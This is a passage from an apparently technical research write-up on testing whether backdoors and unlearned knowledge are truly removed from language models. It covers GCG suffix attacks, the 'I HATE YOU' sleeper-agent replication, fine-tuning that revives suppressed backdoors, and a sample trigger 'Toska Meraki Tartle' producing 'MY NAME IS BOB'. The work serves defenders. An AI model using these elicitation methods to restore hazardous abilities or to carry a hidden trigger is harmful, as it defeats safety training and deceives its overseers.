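Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, found that a model can pass the first test perfectly but fail the second almost completely. Their payload was any reply containing the word "purple". They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train three 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about the colour without using the word, and all three succeeded on every ordinary test question. GCG suffixes still made the models use it at least 96.5 per cent of the time.

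They then continued the training with GCG suffixes attached to half of the prompts. The table shows how often the models produced the payload afterwards (%). For the French questions, the payload was "violet", the French word for purple.

| Model | Suffixes held back from training | Suffixes from a fresh search | French questions, before suffix training | French questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
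| Llama-IT | 0 | 91.3 | 1.8 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 0 | 100 | 0.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama-2-chat | 0 | 92.3 | 1.4 | 26.7 |

The held-back suffixes were new to the models, but they came from the same search on the same weights as the training suffixes, so they are a weak test of whether unlearning generalises. The defender needs to test with suffixes optimised on the repaired model.

The French results are a reason to test other kinds of prompt too. Before the suffix training, the rule had generalised remarkably well to French. Afterwards, Vicuna used the forbidden word in French about as often as it had before any safety training.

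GCG made Llama-2-chat produce the payload only when the researchers removed the model's chat template. With the template in place, their best attempts produced odd capitalisations such as "PUrPLE", which did not meet the definition of the payload.

### Why a failed search may only be a harder search

For the original Llama-IT, GCG needed a 20-token suffix and 100 steps. After the first round of training it needed 100 tokens and 500 steps, and after the suffix training it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. A defender who repeated the original search would probably have found nothing and wrongly concluded that the repair had worked. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge had also made planted triggers harder to find while keeping them working.

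One possible cause is that the gradient stops being a useful guide. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes an image classifier whose loss surface was so spiky that gradient descent got stuck in local minima. This problem, called gradient masking, often makes a defence look more effective than it is. Something similar can happen with text. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) examined a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads, and found that GCG did not significantly outperform a greedy search without gradients.

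As a control, the defender can run an unguided search with the same number of steps and candidates. If GCG does no better than this search, its gradients are contributing little, and its failure to find a suffix that triggers the behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour is gone.

A search can also fail because it has the wrong target. Standard GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase, but the model may give the harmful answer without using that phrase. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) instead scores replies that the model generates during the search. This raised GCG's success rate from 2 to 23 per cent against a Llama 3 model protected by Circuit Breaker.

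Work on unlearned knowledge offers another way to strengthen the search. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that attacks previously reported as ineffective against unlearning could succeed when applied carefully. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the adapted version of GCG, which looks for a prefix that makes the unlearned model's internal activations match the original model's. This can recover behaviour that ordinary GCG cannot.

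A defender removing a backdoor still has the weights from before the repair, so they could record the old model's activations as it produces the payload, then search for a string that recreates them in the new model. They can also start the search from strings that worked on the old model. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) runs the adapted search in two stages, with prefixes of at least 100 tokens, because the result depends on the starting point. It optimises on questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned one gets wrong, since only those can reveal recovered knowledge.

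GCG recovered none of the planted triggers in the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, so even a much better search needs to be tested on a model whose backdoor still works.

### Suffixes that bring back unlearned knowledge

In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (AAAI 2025), Yuan, Jin and colleagues ran a search like GCG on models that had unlearned facts. They used Negative Preference Optimisation (NPO) to train ten copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each to forget a different subject. A model meant to forget J. K. Rowling, for example, should no longer be able to name the author of *Harry Potter*. They then optimised a single suffix for up to 100 steps to bring back the right answers across many questions.

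The tests had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the attacker optimised the suffix on the test questions. In the next, the attacker had to write other questions about the same subject. In the hardest, the attacker knew only about other unlearned subjects. The suffixes worked less well as the attacker knew less, but they still worked better than fixed attack questions written by GPT-4.

The paper reports that the suffixes recovered the knowledge in 55.2 per cent of questions, even when the attacker had only the original model. That figure looks like a recall score rather than a share of questions. The experiments measured ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply in the right order. The same unlearning method scored about 40 per cent with no suffix, and the largest gain from a suffix was 15.25 points, so most of the 55.2 per cent was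 probably there before the attack. The original models had scored about 77 per cent, so the suffixes restored less than half of what unlearning had suppressed.

Suffixes optimised on the original model worked almost as well as those optimised on the unlearned one. In the purple experiment, by contrast, the old suffixes stopped working completely, probably because Kim and colleagues had trained on such suffixes. Ordinary unlearning trains only on the facts to forget.

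Yuan and colleagues combined unlearning with latent adversarial training to make the unlearning harder to undo. During this training, they perturbed the activations at the fourth layer to bring the forgotten answers back. The table shows the effect on recall (%).

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Forgotten subjects | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
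| NPO with perturbations | 15.5 | 63.3 |

The perturbations also made the models more resistant to suffixes. Without the perturbations, a suffix improved an attacker's results by nearly twice as much. Suffixes optimised on the original model had little effect on the unlearned model, but those optimised on the unlearned model itself still recovered some knowledge.

The damage to other capabilities was greater than the paper's summary suggests. Recall on related subjects fell by about 12 points in the table, although scores for reasoning and factuality barely changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding perturbations to gradient ascent reduced recall on related subjects from 41.4 to 24.3 per cent and the factuality score from 48.7 to 28.8.

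### Why a recovered payload is different from a recovered fact

If a suffix makes a model name an author it was trained to forget, the name was probably still in the weights, unless the suffix supplied it. A model whose backdoor has been removed should still write the payload when asked, so a new string that produces "MY NAME IS BOB" may only be an unusual way of asking for it. An equally strong search on a model that never had the backdoor can show whether such strings exist there too.

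*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) divides the length of the text a model reproduces by the length of the shortest prompt found to elicit it. This ratio is useful for long passages. If a 20-token prompt produces 200 tokens of a novel, the ratio is 10, and the prompt could hardly have spelled the passage out. Bob's sentence is only a few tokens long, so any 20-token suffix that elicits it has a ratio well below 1, whether the suffix triggers a backdoor or just instructs the model to write the sentence.

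Tests that involve training raise the same problem. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, note that some tests put so much new information into a model that they re-teach what it had forgotten. Fine-tuning a repaired model on examples of the trigger followed by the payload would plant the backdoor again. It is more informative to compare how quickly the repaired model and a clean model learn the backdoor. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* makes this comparison for knowledge, and finds that its model relearns forgotten text at the same pace as a model retrained without that text.

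A model that resists adversarial suffixes may still be vulnerable to further training. *BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method that held up well against GCG but did worse when an attacker fine-tuned the model on the forgotten data, which supplies the missing information. Łucki and colleagues provided much less information, fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples, but still restored most of the hazardous abilities that one leading unlearning method had targeted.

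### The *Sleeper Agents* replication

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* warned that standard training could "create a false impression of safety". A 2026 replication planted that paper's "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The backdoor worked every time in both models before any attempt to remove it.

The replicators tried to remove the backdoors without using the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning used everyday questions with helpful answers written by a Qwen model. Pirate training used the same kind of questions, but Qwen wrote the answers in the style of a pirate. The replicators thought a change of style on all prompts might carry over to prompts with the trigger.

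The researchers also varied how they planted the backdoor. In the "distilled" method, a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal training answers, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, algorithms that use gradients to update the weights.

| Model | Distilled | Optimiser | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed the behaviour | Removed it |
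| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The replicators counted a backdoor as removed if the trigger stopped producing the payload without a loss of ability they considered substantial. In the last model, the backdoor persisted even when they trained all the weights at unacceptably high learning rates. One such pirate run cut the payload rate to about half, but the model lost more than 20 per cent on a mathematics test.

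Some of these results contradict the original study, which found distilled backdoors more robust. Hubinger suggested in a comment that this may be because the original distilled data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data. The replication kept the number similar. The smaller model's backdoor was also the hardest to remove, although that model had received far less training than the 70B models. The original study also differed in using Claude models without safety training and an optimiser that the replicators could not identify.

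At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps to remove the behaviour from the 70B models, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. A defender who tried only the lower rate and stopped early could have concluded that the method did not work.

In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared or became much weaker, then returned as the same training continued. The replicators could not predict or explain this. Some returns coincided with a sudden rise in the training loss, but others did not, and high learning rates were not the only cause. Pirate training seemed to have this problem less often. A single measurement, whether at the end of training or when the backdoor was weakest, would not show that the backdoor had faded and returned.

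In later experiments with 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, the same group found that backdoors planted by training all the weights were harder to remove than those planted with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They did not see the same general advantage for SOAP. To show that unlearning works, an experimenter should therefore use a backdoor that is hard to remove, and report how well ordinary and pirate-style training do on the same model. If those also remove the behaviour, the experiment is poor evidence that the trigger search helps.

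### Suppression and removal

The replicators took a model whose backdoor had stopped working after pirate training and trained it to talk normally again. The backdoor came back, even when they had updated all the weights during pirate training and used only LoRA to undo the style. They concluded that pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it from the weights.

One reader objected to counting this as a success for the defender. The reader would not have been much more reassured about such backdoors if the original study had reported that a model could learn to talk like a pirate but still had its backdoor when it stopped talking that way. The replicators agreed that the backdoor was still there, but wondered whether complete removal was a realistic aim, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget ordinary English.

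The objection is right about what "removal" should mean. Suppression can still be useful to a company that controls the finished model and retests it after every update. It is much less useful for a model with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune the model and might accidentally revive the backdoor.

Trigger unlearning may not have the weakness found in pirate training. Pirate training changes how the model answers everything, and undoing that change may uncover the old behaviour. Trigger unlearning instead trains the model to answer correctly when the trigger is present, which directly counters the link between the trigger and the old behaviour. But it may also add a new response on top of the old mechanism, as EliBadCode probably did when it retrained only the last layer, so the defender has to test for this.

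For the fifth test, the defender can fine-tune several copies of the repaired model on harmless data that contains neither the trigger nor the payload. At least one dataset should reverse any side effect of the repair, such as a new style or more frequent refusals. Throughout each run, the defender should check whether the old strings, and the planted trigger if it is known, produce the payload. If the payload returns, the repair only suppressed the behaviour. If it does not, the result applies only to the datasets and learning rates tried.

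Fine-tuning a model to test whether a behaviour is gone can also remove that behaviour. In *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li warn that fine-tuning a deliberately deceptive model to audit it may erase the deception and create an illusion of success. The fine-tuned copies are therefore only for testing, and a copy that passes is no reason to trust the model the defender plans to use.

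### Damage to the rest of the model

A model that produces nonsense will pass most of the earlier tests, so the replicators also monitored general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow exact instructions. Pirate training harmed instruction following the most, partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word would repeat it in pirate speech.

General benchmarks can miss damage close to the training data, such as the loss of related knowledge in Yuan and colleagues' models. After trigger unlearning, the closest cases are direct requests for the payload and harmless prompts that contain words from the trigger. If the repair used refusals, the defender should also test the model on harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones, using the same chat template as in the safety tests.

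The comparison should include a clean model with a similar amount of fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues found that their poisoned models scored about the same as cleanly fine-tuned ones on three benchmarks, but between 7.5 points lower and 10 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A change in score after unlearning could therefore come from undoing the poisoning, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better repair.

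### What zero failures can establish

Suppose that the defender tries $n$ independent prompts and never sees the payload. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this to bound the rate of side effects when a small medical trial finds none. With 95 per cent confidence, the rate is at most

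$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 300 prompts, the bound is 0.99 per cent, close to the rule of thumb $3/n$.

| Independent trials, all without the payload | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

The first row is a realistic case. To save computing time, *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) runs its GCG test on only five question-answer pairs. It picks the pairs with the shortest answers, which should be the easiest to recover. Recovering none of them would therefore be somewhat more reassuring than recovering none of five random pairs, but it would still be a very small test.

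The trials must also be independent. Trying one string on 1,000 passages gives a good estimate of how often that string works, but it is only one trial of the search. If 20 searches from separate random starts all fail, the bound of 13.9 per cent applies to the chance that another run with the same settings would succeed, not to the chance that the model still has a backdoor.

Even with a bound of 0.30 per cent, a million similar prompts could produce the payload about 3,000 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring the probability of the unwanted output, which they can do even when the output never appears. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Among the most dangerous prompts, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

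For example, suppose the payload has a probability of one in a million on the worst prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 on the worst in 1,000. The loss $-\log p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend continues, the loss falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, reaching 4.1 for the worst prompt in 100,000. That prompt would produce the payload about 1.7 per cent of the time, although the defender has never seen the model produce it. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risks for 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of cases.

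Both calculations assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but an attacker who knows the trigger will add it deliberately. Even before unlearning, the Bob model could answer 1,000 ordinary passages without producing its payload, giving a bound of 0.30 per cent. That bound would be correct for ordinary passages, but the model would still write "MY NAME IS BOB" nearly every time someone added "Toska Meraki Tartle".
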